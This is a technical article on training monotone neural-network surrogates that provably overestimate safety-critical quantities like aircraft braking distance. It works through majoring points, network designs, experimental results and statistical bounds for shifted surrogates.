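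Gauffriau and colleagues get their majoring points from a cover, a set of boxes that together contain the domain. The box from *y* to *y*′ contains every *x* that is at least *y* and less than *y*′ in each input, so *y* is its lowest corner and *y*′ its highest. Each box supplies one majoring point, which pairs *y* with *f*(*y*′), the value of the reference function at the highest corner.

The proof that these are majoring points takes one line. Suppose *g* is monotone and *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*y*′). Then for every *x* in the box,

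*g*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*y*′) ≥ *f*(*x*).

The left inequality holds because *g* is monotone and *x* is at or above *y*. The middle one is the condition the engineer checks. The right one holds because *f* is monotone and *x* is at or below *y*′. Every *x* in the domain lies in some box, so *g* never underestimates *f*.

Both functions have to be monotone. An ordinary network could pass every check and still fall below *f* inside a box, because its value at one corner doesn't limit its values elsewhere.

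The chain also shows why the surrogate loses accuracy. At the box's lowest corner, *f*(*y*) would be enough, but the surrogate has to return at least *f*(*y*′), so it overshoots there by at least the rise of *f* across the box. A tight surrogate therefore needs boxes across which *f* rises only a little.

### Choosing the boxes by repeated halving

The simplest cover is a regular grid, but it spends as many boxes on regions where *f* is nearly flat as on regions where *f* is steep. Gauffriau and colleagues present it mainly for teaching. Their main algorithm adapts the boxes to the function:

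1. Start with one box that contains the whole domain.
2. Compute *f* at the lowest and highest corners of each box. Keep the box if *f* rises by no more than a chosen tolerance between them, or if the box has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.
3. Cut every other box in half along each input. With *d* inputs this gives 2ᵈ smaller boxes. Test them in the same way.
4. Stop when no box is left to cut.

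The minimum size matters when *f* jumps. If a stopping distance jumps by 500 metres when the simulation switches to another regime, it will rise by at least 500 metres across the box around the jump, however often the algorithm halves that box. With a minimum size, the algorithm stops halving the box once it is small enough and accepts a large overshoot in a very narrow region.

The minimum size also limits the running time. If the domain is 40 metres per second wide and the minimum is 0.1, the algorithm finishes within nine rounds of halving. But in the worst case, the number of boxes grows as fast as for a regular grid, and with six inputs every cut replaces one box with 64.

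### A worked example

Suppose an aircraft brakes at a steady 2 metres per second squared, so that its stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*²/4 metres. The domain runs from 40 up to but not including 80 metres per second, and the tolerance is 300 metres. The algorithm tests eleven boxes and keeps six of them.

| Box (m/s) | *f* at the lower end (m) | *f* at the upper end (m) | Rise (m) | Result |
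|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,200 | cut |
| 40 to 60 | 400 | 900 | 500 | cut |
| 60 to 80 | 900 | 1,600 | 700 | cut |
| 40 to 50 | 400 | 625 | 225 | keep |
| 50 to 60 | 625 | 900 | 275 | keep |
| 60 to 70 | 900 | 1,225 | 325 | cut |
| 70 to 80 | 1,225 | 1,600 | 375 | cut |
| 60 to 65 | 900 | 1,056.25 | 156.25 | keep |
| 65 to 70 | 1,056.25 | 1,225 | 168.75 | keep |
| 70 to 75 | 1,225 | 1,406.25 | 181.25 | keep |
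| 75 to 80 | 1,406.25 | 1,600 | 193.75 | keep |

Pairing the lower end of each kept box with the distance at its upper end gives the majoring points (40, 625), (50, 900), (60, 1056.25), (65, 1225), (70, 1406.25) and (75, 1600). Finding them took only seven runs of the reference function, because neighbouring boxes share an end.

These points define a safe surrogate without any network. For each speed, the surrogate finds the box that contains it and returns the value at the box's upper end. If several boxes contain the same input, it returns the smallest of their values. This gives a step function. It overshoots most at exactly 50 metres per second, where it returns 900 metres instead of the true 625, an excess of 275 metres. Averaged over all speeds, the excess is about 109 metres.

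Four boxes would be enough for this curve, since cuts at about 52.9, 63.2 and 72.1 metres per second would give each box a rise of exactly 300 metres. Even six boxes of equal width would do slightly better than the six from halving, with a largest excess of 256 metres. Halving is more useful when *f* is almost flat over most of the domain and steep or discontinuous in a few places. Gauffriau and colleagues consider finding the best possible cover intractable and settle for a rule that is easy to run.

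The step function needs a table with one entry per box, which may be too large for the aircraft's computer when there are several inputs. A network takes up the same memory however many majoring points there are. But it cannot be more accurate than the table, because by the chain of inequalities, a monotone network that passes every check is at or above the step function at every input. In practice it is usually higher. If we join the six majoring points with straight lines and continue at 1,600 metres after the last one, the largest excess is still 275 metres, but the average excess rises from 109 to 197 metres.

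### When the engineer has only a fixed dataset

So far we have assumed that the engineer can run the reference function at any input. Sometimes there is only a dataset of past runs, and none of them lies exactly at a corner of a box. Monotonicity still provides an upper bound. A data point dominates *x* if it is at least as large as *x* in every input, and the value of *f* at such a point cannot be lower than *f*(*x*). Gauffriau and colleagues use the smallest of these values:

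*f̃*(*x*) = the minimum of *f*(*x*ᵢ) over all data points *x*ᵢ that dominate *x*.

Suppose the dataset holds three simulated landings. An aircraft at 60 metres per second with a mass of 70 tonnes needs 1,000 metres, one at 70 metres per second and 60 tonnes needs 1,200, and one at 80 metres per second and 80 tonnes needs 2,000. A landing at 55 metres per second and 65 tonnes is slower and lighter than the 1,000-metre case, so it needs at most 1,000 metres. For a landing at 65 metres per second and 65 tonnes, the only case that is both faster and heavier is the third, so the bound is 2,000 metres.

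The bound *f̃* is itself monotone and never below *f*, so the algorithm can use it in place of *f* everywhere. The algorithm then needs one more stopping test: it keeps any box with no more than a chosen number of data points, because smaller boxes would hardly improve the bound.

But *f̃* has no value where no data point dominates *x*. Without the 2,000-metre landing, we would have no upper bound for the aircraft at 65 metres per second and 65 tonnes. Every cover includes a box that reaches the upper corner of the domain, where all inputs have their largest values. The majoring value for this box is *f̃* at that corner. Unless there is a data point at or beyond the corner, the box has no majoring point and the guarantee does not extend to it. Other boxes along the upper edges of the domain have the same problem, and a single data point at the corner solves it for all of them.

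A dataset on a regular grid normally includes the corner, but random data almost never does. If six inputs vary independently and uniformly, the chance that a random case falls in the top tenth of the range for all six is one in a million, so even 100,000 random runs would probably include no such case. The engineer can add one run at the corner, or use any proven upper limit on *f* as the value there. If neither is possible, the engineer has to shrink the domain until the existing data dominates all of it.

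### Making the network monotone

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation function. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, then raising an input cannot lower the output of any unit, or of the network as a whole. This condition is stricter than necessary, because some networks with negative weights are monotone too. But it is easy to enforce, and it guarantees that the network is monotone for every input, not just those in the training data.

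The most common activation function, ReLU, does not work well here. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is convex, meaning its graph bends only upwards. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and applying ReLU to them keeps them convex, so the whole network can only represent convex functions.

This would not harm the stopping-distance example, since *v*²/4 is convex. But suppose a reference function levels off, with the value 0 at the lower end of the domain, 90 in the middle and 100 at the upper end. A convex function's value in the middle is at most the average of its values at the two ends, so a convex surrogate can reach 90 there only if its end values add up to at least 180. The reference function's end values add up to 100, so the surrogate overshoots by at least 80 at the two ends combined, however large the network is and however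 long the engineer trains it.

Networks without negative weights have another limit besides convexity. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that raising one input of such a ReLU network can never make the output less sensitive to another. The larger of two numbers, max(*x*₁, *x*₂), is monotone and convex but breaks this rule. At (0.6, 0.2) the output rises with *x*₁, but if *x*₂ increases to 0.9, small changes in *x*₁ have no effect. As a result, however large the network is, its average error in approximating this function on the unit square stays above a fixed positive amount. Engineers often need this kind of function, for instance when a design has to meet the stricter of two load requirements.

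Gauffriau and colleagues instead use tanh(*t*/*θ*), an S-shaped curve that bends upwards, then downwards, and levels off at both ends. The smaller *θ* is, the more the curve resembles a step. They rely on Daniels and Velikova's 2010 theorem that networks with non-negative weights and as many hidden layers as inputs can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as desired. Its proof uses exact step functions as activations.

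We can build such a network for the stopping-distance example by hand. We start from a constant 625 metres and add five tanh units with *θ* = 0.5, each rescaled to rise from 0 to its full height. We centre them 1 metre per second before the speeds 50, 60, 65, 70 and 75, and set their heights to the five jumps of the step function, which are 275, 156.25, 168.75, 181.25 and 193.75 metres. The output is a smooth staircase, but a tanh unit never quite reaches its full height. At 50 metres per second the network returns about 895 metres, short of the required 900. Five of the six checks fail, by between 3 and 5 metres. If we add 5 metres to the constant, all six pass, and the largest excess is still about 275 metres.

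### Training with an offset

Training needs the same kind of allowance, because a network that merely aims at the required values will land slightly below some of them. The loss of Gauffriau and colleagues therefore aims at a target that lies an offset *β* above each required value. If *t* = *g*(*a*ᵢ) − *b*ᵢ is the distance by which the network exceeds the required value, the penalty is

- *α*⁺(*t* − *β*)² if *t* ≥ *β*;
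- *α*⁻|*t* − *β*|ᵖ if *t* < *β*.

Choosing *α*⁻ larger than *α*⁺ penalizes falling short of the target more than exceeding it. With an offset of 5 metres, *α*⁺ = 1, *α*⁻ = 10 and *p* = 2 (values invented for illustration), an output 7 metres above the required value gets a penalty of 4. An output 3 metres above is safe but gets a penalty of 40, because it is 2 metres below the target. An output 1 metre below the required value gets 360.

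The training method is projected gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights and biases a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Here, the algorithm also sets every negative weight to zero after each step, so the network is monotone throughout training. The biases can take any value.

### What Proposition 3 guarantees

Gauffriau and colleagues then prove that this loss works under ideal conditions. For any positive *β*, *α*⁻ and *p*, if the network is large enough and *θ* is small enough, every choice of weights and biases that minimises the total loss satisfies *g*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ *b*ᵢ at every majoring point (Proposition 3).

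In the proof, a network that falls below even one required value misses its target there by more than *β*, which alone adds more than *α*⁻*β*ᵖ to its loss. With the invented numbers above, *α*⁻*β*ᵖ is 250. But a large enough network can come so close to all the targets that its total loss is at most 250, so a network that falls below a required value cannot have the lowest loss.

For the six majoring points in the example, a network that comes within 2 metres of every target is close enough. With 10,000 points and the same settings, it would have to come within 5 centimetres, because the errors at all the points add up. A larger offset relaxes this requirement but makes the surrogate less tight.

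The proposition gives no threshold for "large enough", and it applies only to the global minimum, the lowest loss that any weights can achieve. Gradient descent may stop at a worse solution, and usually nobody can tell how far that solution's loss is above the minimum.

The proof also has a gap when the boxes differ in size and there are two or more inputs. Suppose *f* equals 100 times the second input in some region. A large box from (0, 0) to (2, 2) then has the majoring value 200, and a smaller box beside it, from (2, 0) to (3, 1), has the majoring value 100. A monotone network that returns at least 200 at (0, 0) must also return at least 200 at (2, 0), so it cannot come close to both targets. Gauffriau and colleagues note that the step function need not be monotone, but they assume in the proof that a network can match every target. For these two points alone, the loss with our invented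 settings is lowest when the network returns about 196 at both, which fails the check at (0, 0) because it is below 200.

The fix is to raise the value at each majoring point, before training, to the largest value at any majoring point at or below it in every input. Here the 100 becomes 200. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because every monotone network that satisfies the original list must also satisfy the raised one.

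These limits don't affect the overestimation proof, which requires only that the trained network be monotone and satisfy the list. To check the list, the engineer evaluates the network once at each majoring point and compares the result with the required value. If any check fails, Gauffriau and colleagues recommend enlarging the network and training again. They left *θ* at 1 in their experiments, and all their trained networks passed.

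Instead of retraining the network, we can add the largest shortfall to its final bias, as we did with the hand-built staircase. This makes every check pass and keeps the network monotone. But it also raises every prediction by the same amount, so it makes sense only when the shortfall is small.

### Monotone networks that are easier to train

The overestimation proof holds for any model that is monotone on the whole domain, so engineers can replace the tanh network with a better monotone model and keep the guarantee. Penalizing decreases between sampled inputs during training does not ensure monotonicity, because the model may still decrease elsewhere.

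*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the many designs for monotone networks back to Sill's min-max network of 1997, which takes the maximum over several minima of linear functions whose weights have restricted signs. Other researchers train an ordinary network and then use a solver to check whether it is monotone, sometimes alternating between training and repair. This restricts the network less, but Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

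Sartor and colleagues set out to remove the need for S-shaped activation functions such as tanh. These curves are almost flat at both ends, where gradient descent barely changes the weights. Networks with non-negative weights easily reach these flat regions, and a poor choice of starting weights can slow training considerably. ReLU is flat on only one side, but with non-negative weights it allows only convex functions.

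Their first solution requires every weight to be zero or negative. A layer with such weights reverses the direction of every effect, and the next layer reverses it again, so a network with an even number of layers is monotone. The sign changes also invert every other ReLU. An ordinary ReLU is flat for low inputs and an inverted one for high inputs, so combining them gives a ramp that is flat at both ends, much like tanh. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of this kind are enough to fit any monotone function at any finite set of points, however many inputs the function has.

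The same theorem covers tanh with non-negative weights, and it is the result required to prove Proposition 3 once the majoring values are consistent. But it establishes only that suitable weights exist. The construction in the proof uses one first-layer unit for every pair of points, so 10,000 majoring points would require about 50 million units.

The second solution lets each weight have either sign. Positive weights multiply *σ*(*x*), where *σ* is the activation function, and negative weights multiply *σ*(−*x*). Since *σ*(−*x*) falls as *x* rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises, so the layer is monotone whatever the weights are. The engineer can use ordinary gradient descent and standard starting weights, and no longer has to set weights to zero after each step.

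In tests on five public datasets, this design had a mean squared error of 7.3 when predicting the fuel economy of cars, compared with 10.3 for a network with non-negative weights and S-shaped activations. It also classified heart disease correctly in 94% of cases, compared with 89% for the other network. The two performed about equally on the remaining three datasets. These results suggest that the design would also follow the majoring points more closely, but the tests measured ordinary accuracy and did not require the network to overestimate.

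*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) removes the constraint in another way. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection between units has an adjustable curve instead of a single weight. The curve's shape depends on a sequence of coefficients, and the curve rises if each coefficient is larger than the one before. Krasnov and colleagues compute each coefficient as the previous one plus the exponential of a free parameter. Exponentials are always positive, so the curve rises whatever values the parameters take in training.

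They fitted random monotone polynomials with two, four and six inputs. With four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 for the monotone version and 105 for the unconstrained one, which had badly overfitted its training data. So a monotone design can improve accuracy as well as safety when the reference function is monotone. But a smooth version of the min-max network, published in 2024, did equally well with four inputs and slightly better with two and six. The new design's main advantage is that people can inspect its curves one by one.

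### Max-Monotone Networks and the problem of many inputs

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) returns to minima and maxima with its Max-Monotone Network, which has several branches. Each branch computes a few linear functions of the inputs with non-negative weights, takes the largest, and passes it through a small monotone network, except for one branch that simply uses the largest input. The output is the smallest branch result. The maximum or minimum of monotone functions is also monotone, and taking the minimum lets the network represent non-convex shapes.

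Alavi and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a unit cube. Their construction closely resembles the bound *f̃* for fixed datasets. Each grid point gets its own branch, which returns the function's value at that point for every input the point dominates and rises steeply beyond it. The minimum over all branches is roughly the smallest known value among the grid points that dominate the input. This minimum can underestimate a reference function that jumps just beyond a grid point, because the function can rise faster than the branch. An engineer would therefore still have to check the majoring points. With six inputs and a grid spacing of one tenth, the construction needs 11⁶ branches, or about 1.8 million.

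Alavi and colleagues designed the network for a different task, proving that a system such as a road network or a power grid never enters an unsafe state. They look for a monotone function that stays low along every path the system can take from its starting states and is high on all unsafe states. As with majoring points, monotonicity lets them replace conditions on whole boxes with inequalities at the corners. Their loss is the sum of the squared violations of these inequalities, so when it reaches exactly zero, training can stop and the network is a valid proof of safety. If the loss doesn't reach zero, the algorithm refines the boxes and tries again, and it may eventually stop without a proof.

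With this method they certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators using 13,666 runs of a simulator. Their result that the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs assumes that adding inputs does not increase the number of boxes, so the method avoids the explosive growth in boxes only for some questions. A few large boxes can be enough to show that a system stays below a threshold, but not to estimate a stopping distance or a structural load, where the surrogate has to follow the reference function closely and *f* may rise only a little across each box.

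This already becomes a problem with 11 inputs. Kim and Mak (2026), in *Isotonic surrogate modeling for computer experiments with many input variables*, study a simulator that computes the largest deflection of an aircraft wing's main spar from the dynamic pressure and ten lift multipliers, one for each of ten points along the spar. The deflection rises with every input, so the simulator meets the assumption of Gauffriau and colleagues. Kim and Mak trained several statistical surrogates on just 110 runs. Two existing monotone models predicted worse than a standard model that ignored monotonicity, probably because they rely on grids, which had to be very coarse for the models to finish within 30 minutes.

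Kim and Mak's own model avoids the grid. It transforms each input with a separate monotone curve, adds up the results and passes the sum through one more monotone curve. This made it more accurate than the standard model, and its predictions are monotone by design. It does not overestimate by design, but it could replace the neural network if it satisfied a list of majoring points. The list would be hard to obtain, because cutting the domain in half once along each of the 11 inputs gives 2,048 boxes, each with its own highest corner to simulate, and cutting every box the same way again gives more than 4 million.

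## What the overestimating network achieved and what its guarantee leaves out

Gauffriau and colleagues tested their method on two invented functions and one aircraft simulation. All the networks had four layers of 64 units. Some were monotone and trained on majoring points. The others, for comparison, were ordinary networks trained with squared error on either the true values or the true values plus a constant.

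### The two invented functions

The one-dimensional function runs from −10 to 10 and jumps sharply at −1 and at 1. The test set contained 100,000 random inputs.

| Surrogate | Samples | Root mean squared error | At or above the reference | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 200 | 0.04 or 0.4 | 51.9% | no |
| Ordinary network, targets raised by 0.5 | 200 | 0.59 | 99.5% | no |
| Step function, no network | 200 | 0.10 | 100% | yes |
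| Monotone network, grid points | 200 | 0.23 | 100% | yes |
| Monotone network, adaptive points | 200 | 0.55 | 100% | yes |
| Monotone network, points from a fixed dataset | 500 | 0.60 | 100% | yes |

The paper prints the first error as "04", so the position of the decimal point is uncertain.

The monotone network trained on grid points was both safer and more accurate than the raised network, probably because of the jumps. Each jump is about 8 units or more, and an ordinary network smooths it over a short distance, where adding 0.5 is far too little. The raised network failed on 0.5% of the range, a total length of 0.1, which is also the average distance between neighbouring samples. Majoring points require a large margin just before a jump and a small one elsewhere, whereas an added constant would have to be large everywhere.

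The network trained on the adaptive points was worse than the one trained on the grid, even though both sets of points required nearly the same average margin (0.23 and 0.24). The difference must have come from how closely each network fit its points, and Gauffriau and colleagues tuned the training loss only coarsely.

The two-dimensional test used the same function, applied to the distance from one corner of a 15-by-15 square. For this test, the paper reports only how many majoring points each method needed. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 had 22,500 points, while repeated halving gave 14,898 points at a setting of 0.5 and 3,315 at a setting of 2. The paper uses the same symbol for the spacing and these settings, but they can hardly be the same quantity, because halving the square until the boxes are no larger than 0.5 gives at most 4,096 boxes, well below the 14,898 points reported. The settings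 are presumably the tolerances for the rise across a box.

On that reading, adaptive splitting helped. Away from the jumps, the function rises by up to about 0.85 across a grid box. The setting of 0.5 therefore gave a tighter bound there with a third fewer points. The setting of 2 used 85% fewer points but allowed a much larger overshoot.

### The aircraft function

For the six-input aircraft simulation, Gauffriau and colleagues had 150,000 runs on a regular grid and another 150,000 at random inputs.

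| Network | Training points | Root mean squared error | At or above the reference | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150,000 | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary, targets raised by 300 | 150,000 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Monotone, grid points | 150,000 | 309.3 | 100% | yes |
| Monotone, points from random runs | 110,000 | 445.7 | not reported | yes |

Since the raised network passed the same test with a slightly smaller error, the construction bought a proof here and no accuracy.

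Most of the overshoot comes from the coarse grid. With six inputs, 150,000 points allow only about seven values per input. The output rises by 263 on average from the lowest corner of a grid box to the highest, and a guaranteed network must overshoot by at least this rise at the lowest corner.

The network trained on points from random runs had a 44% larger error, probably because each bound had to come from whichever run happened to dominate the box. Gauffriau and colleagues do not say how they bounded the function along the upper edges of the domain, where random runs usually provide no bound.

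### Can a raised network be guaranteed too?

A raised network is not guaranteed to overestimate even if the constant is at least as large as the rise across every box, contrary to a remark by Gauffriau and colleagues. The condition ensures that the training targets satisfy the list of majoring points, but the network's outputs may still fall below those targets. The unraised aircraft network was below the reference function on 35% of test inputs, so a raised one probably falls below many of its targets too. Even a network that hit every target could dip between them, because it isn't constrained to be monotone.

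An engineer could close both gaps after training, the first by adding the largest shortfall to the final bias and the second by proving that the network is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) obtains such a proof for ReLU networks by turning the search for a violation into a mixed integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the overestimation proof applies to the ordinary network too. But an ordinary network can easily have small wiggles where the reference function is almost flat, and one wiggle is enough to fail the test.

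### Fewer actions and less memory

The aircraft compares the output with a threshold to decide whether an action is safe. If a low output means "safe", an overshoot of about 300 blocks a safe action whenever the true value is below the threshold by less than about 300. How much this matters in practice depends on how many flights have true values in that range. Gauffriau and colleagues don't report that number, but they call the results acceptable for the application.

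In return, the network stores 17,088 numbers, about a ninth as many as the grid has. At four bytes each, they take 68 kilobytes instead of 600. This saving is small compared with the 120-megabyte limit for older certified avionics. Unless this function is allotted much less memory than that, the aircraft could have stored the step function as a table, which would also overestimate by less. The network saves more memory when the grid is finer.

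### More inputs

With six inputs, halving the grid spacing roughly halves the overshoot but takes 64 times as many runs, or about 9.6 million. If that pattern continued, it would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ runs to reduce the average rise across a box from 263 to 3.3, the error of the ordinary network.

Better-placed boxes help with some functions, but no method avoids the growth for all of them. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*, Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010) study monotone functions of *d* inputs, with all inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. They prove that merely estimating such a function's average to within *ε* can take at least 2ᵈ(1 − 2*ε*) runs, even if the method chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. For 20 inputs and *ε* = 0.25, that is 524,288 runs.

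Their proof uses a function that is 0 where the inputs add up to less than *d*/2 and 1 elsewhere. A run that returns 0 shows that the function is also 0 at every input that is no larger in any coordinate, but those inputs fill at most 1/2ᵈ of the domain. The same limit applies to a run that returns 1, which shows that the function is 1 at every input that is no smaller in any coordinate. After *n* runs, the function could still be 0 or 1 on at least 1 − *n*/2ᵈ of the domain.

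A surrogate that must never underestimate has to return at least 1 throughout the open region, although the true function is 0 on half of the domain. With 20 inputs and 100,000 runs, it therefore overshoots by at least 0.40 on average, compared with 0.5 for a constant surrogate of 1, which needs no runs.

For six inputs and *ε* = 0.25, the formula gives only 32 runs, so it does not explain the aircraft result. An earlier theorem by Papageorgiou, which Hinrichs and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It shows that the worst-case error in estimating the average shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −1/*d*. With six inputs, halving that error takes about 64 times as many runs, as it does for the grid.

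Random sampling can estimate the average to within about 0.01 from 10,000 runs, however many inputs there are, but an average does not bound individual values. *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions* (2018) considers the harder task of approximating the whole function. With random sampling, the number of runs needed for this task does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but it still grows too fast for the problem to count as tractable.

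All these results concern the hardest monotone functions. A simulation with 20 inputs may depend strongly on only two of them, and a few long, thin boxes could then be enough.

### A reference function that is not quite monotone

The overestimation proof also assumes that the reference function *f* is monotone. If raising the inputs can lower *f*, but never by more than *δ*, then *f*(*x*) is at most *f*(*y*′) + *δ* for any *x* in a box with highest corner *y*′. The surrogate therefore underestimates by at most *δ*, and adding *δ* to every majoring value restores the guarantee.

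The engineer still has to justify the value of *δ*. If a simulation's numerical solver always stops within 1 metre of a monotone function, *δ* = 2 metres is enough. A program's own rules can cause larger violations. The Midway laptop program once showed a landing distance 80 feet shorter on the more slippery surface, so its *δ* would have to be at least 80 feet.

As printed, the formula for the one-dimensional test function falls by 0.39 as the input rises from about 0.45 to 1, probably because of a misprinted minus sign. If the experiment used the printed formula, the proof does not cover that function, even though tests on 100,000 inputs found no underestimate.

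### Measurement error and inputs outside the domain

The guarantee applies to the inputs the surrogate receives, which may differ from the true values because sensors are inexact. Suppose an aircraft needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, as in the earlier example, and its speed sensor reads 60 metres per second with an error of at most 1. The software can give the surrogate 61 instead. Stopping distance rises with speed, so the true distance is at most the distance at 61, which the surrogate does not underestimate. If the true speed is 60, this precaution adds about 30 metres to a distance of 900.

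When several inputs are uncertain, the software sets each one to the upper end of its range, and a single evaluation covers all the combinations. This works because a monotone function takes its extreme values at opposite corners of a box. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses the same fact.

The guarantee covers only sensor errors within the assumed range. If the sensor is accurate to within 1 metre per second in 99.9% of readings, the final prediction is guaranteed to be safe only 99.9% of the time, even though the surrogate's proof covers every input.

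Raising the inputs can also push them out of the domain. If the domain ends at 80 metres per second, the software may raise a reading of 79.5 to 80.5, where nothing has been proved. The domain should therefore extend past the operating limits by at least the sensor error. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities already require manufacturers to over-approximate the operational domain.

Inputs below the domain are easy to handle. If the domain starts at 40 metres per second and the aircraft is moving at 30, the software can enter 40 and get a distance that is safe but longer than necessary. Inputs above the domain are dangerous, particularly with tanh units, which level off. The hand-built staircase network, with its extra 5 metres, never returns more than 1,605 metres, but an aircraft at 100 metres per second needs 2,500.

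The software therefore has to detect such inputs and stop relying on the network. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, describes a NASA design for this kind of problem. When a monitor detects an unsafe context, a function that engineers can certify by traditional means takes over.

### Rounding on the flight computer

The proof treats every output as an exact number, but computers round after each operation. Ducoffe warns that verification tools for neural networks work on high-level code and don't guarantee that a property still holds once engineers embed the network. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, rounding should change a distance of 1,600 metres by far less than a metre. But if engineers compress the output to 8 bits, the values it can take over that range are about 6 metres apart.

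Networks with non-negative weights have an advantage here. In standard computer arithmetic, if one exact result is larger than another, its rounded value is at least as large. Rounded addition therefore preserves order, and so does rounded multiplication by a non-negative weight. If the computer always performs the operations in the same sequence and its version of the activation function never decreases, the rounded network is still monotone. The engineer can then run the majoring-point checks on the flight computer itself, and passing them proves that the installed network overestimates.

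The activation function needs a separate check. A 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can test them all. Ducoffe says that SCADE implementations widely use softsign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|); SCADE is a tool for writing safety-critical software. Because the computer rounds the denominator before dividing, the computed result can fall by one unit in the last digit when *x* rises slightly. A small extra margin at the majoring points can cover such drops.

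### Later work with less monotone networks

Later research connected with Airbus has explored alternatives to networks that are monotone by design. Vidot argues that designs such as that of Gauffriau and colleagues may be harder to train and perform poorly in practice. Ducoffe, who helped develop the 2021 method, also co-wrote the paper behind this part of Vidot's thesis. Her slides *Introducing DECOMON* (2025), about an Airbus verification library, list overestimation and partial monotonicity among the properties engineers might verify in a regression network.

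Vidot starts with an ordinary ReLU network for braking distance and maps where it breaks monotonicity. For example, at the same speed and weight, the predicted distance should be at least as long on a wet runway as on a dry one. A solver searches each region of the input domain for a pair of cases that violates this order. If there is none, the network is monotone there. Otherwise, the solver looks for a pair that respects the order. If there is none, the property fails throughout the region. If there is one, the algorithm splits the region and repeats the search on each part.

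The regions where monotonicity fails throughout give a lower bound on the share of the domain where it fails, and adding the mixed regions gives an upper bound. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) presents the same analysis as evidence a manufacturer could submit for certification.

Such a map could also keep part of an overestimation guarantee valid. The proof compares the network's values only within a single box, so a violation in one box does not affect the others. However, the map would have to cover all inputs, and Vidot's formulation deals with monotonicity in discrete inputs, such as the state of the runway or the brakes.

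Fingerhut and colleagues relax monotonicity in another way. Their network subtracts the output of one monotone network from that of another, so its output can rise and fall. Over a box of inputs, that output is at least the first network's value at the lowest corner minus the second's value at the highest corner. An engineer could require this lower bound to be at least the reference function's maximum on the box, but finding that maximum still requires an assumption about the reference function.

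In tests, these networks explained at least 98.5% of the variation on average, within about one percentage point of ordinary networks. But the bound can be loose. For a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, even the best pair of monotone networks gives a lower bound of −1 over the whole range. To prove that such a surrogate overestimates, the engineer would have to raise it further or use smaller boxes.

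## A braking-distance network shifted upward after training

The monotone construction works only if the reference function never decreases and the boxes are small enough to keep the overshoot tolerable. An engineer who cannot meet both conditions can train an ordinary network, add a constant to every prediction and accept a small, known probability of underestimating. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta developed this approach for braking distance in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, a February 2020 workshop paper. They call a surrogate (1 − ε)-safe if it overestimates with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. The reference function can have any shape, as long as the engineer can run it on inputs drawn from that distribution.

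### From an observed failure rate to a bound

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the surrogate underestimates, and let *p̂* be the share of underestimates among *n* independent random inputs. Bernstein's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, and the limit is tighter when the averaged quantities vary little. Here each quantity is 1 for an underestimate and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny when underestimates are rare. In a standard form, the inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

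*p* ≤ *p̂* + √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ln(1/δ)/*n*) + ln(1/δ)/(3*n*).

Since *p* appears on both sides, the engineer solves for the largest *p* that satisfies the inequality. The risk level δ applies to the random draw of the sample. According to Ducoffe, the bound holds for a fraction 1 − δ of all the input sequences the engineer could have drawn.

The braking-distance study used 181,000 calibration cases and δ = 10⁻⁹. An observed failure rate of 55%, typical of the ordinary network, gives a bound of 55.8%, which is close to the observed rate but too high to be useful. With no underestimates, the bound would be 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative that ignores the variance, would give 7.6 × 10⁻³ in the same case, about 25 times as much.

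### Choosing the shift after seeing the errors

To get from 55% to zero, the engineer runs the surrogate *g* and the reference function *f* on the calibration set, finds the largest underestimate, and adds it to every prediction:

*t*\* = the maximum of *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ) over the calibration cases.

The shifted surrogate *g* + *t*\* then has no underestimates on the calibration set, but only because the engineer chose *t*\* to remove them. Bernstein's inequality no longer applies, because it requires a surrogate fixed before the sample is drawn.

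In an extreme case, the engineer could raise the predictions at only the 181,000 calibration inputs. The observed failure rate would again be zero, and a careless use of the inequality would again give 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. But the surrogate would still underestimate on about 55% of new inputs.

One remedy is to test the shifted surrogate on fresh data. The study also had 181,000 test cases, and a single underestimate among them would give a bound of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. But this requires a second large set of simulation runs, and if the result is poor, the engineer cannot adjust the shift and reuse the same test data.

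Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta instead prove a bound that holds for all shifts at once, including one chosen after looking at the errors. This is possible because a single constant gives the engineer little freedom. Any input that is safe with a shift of 8 is also safe with a shift of 9.

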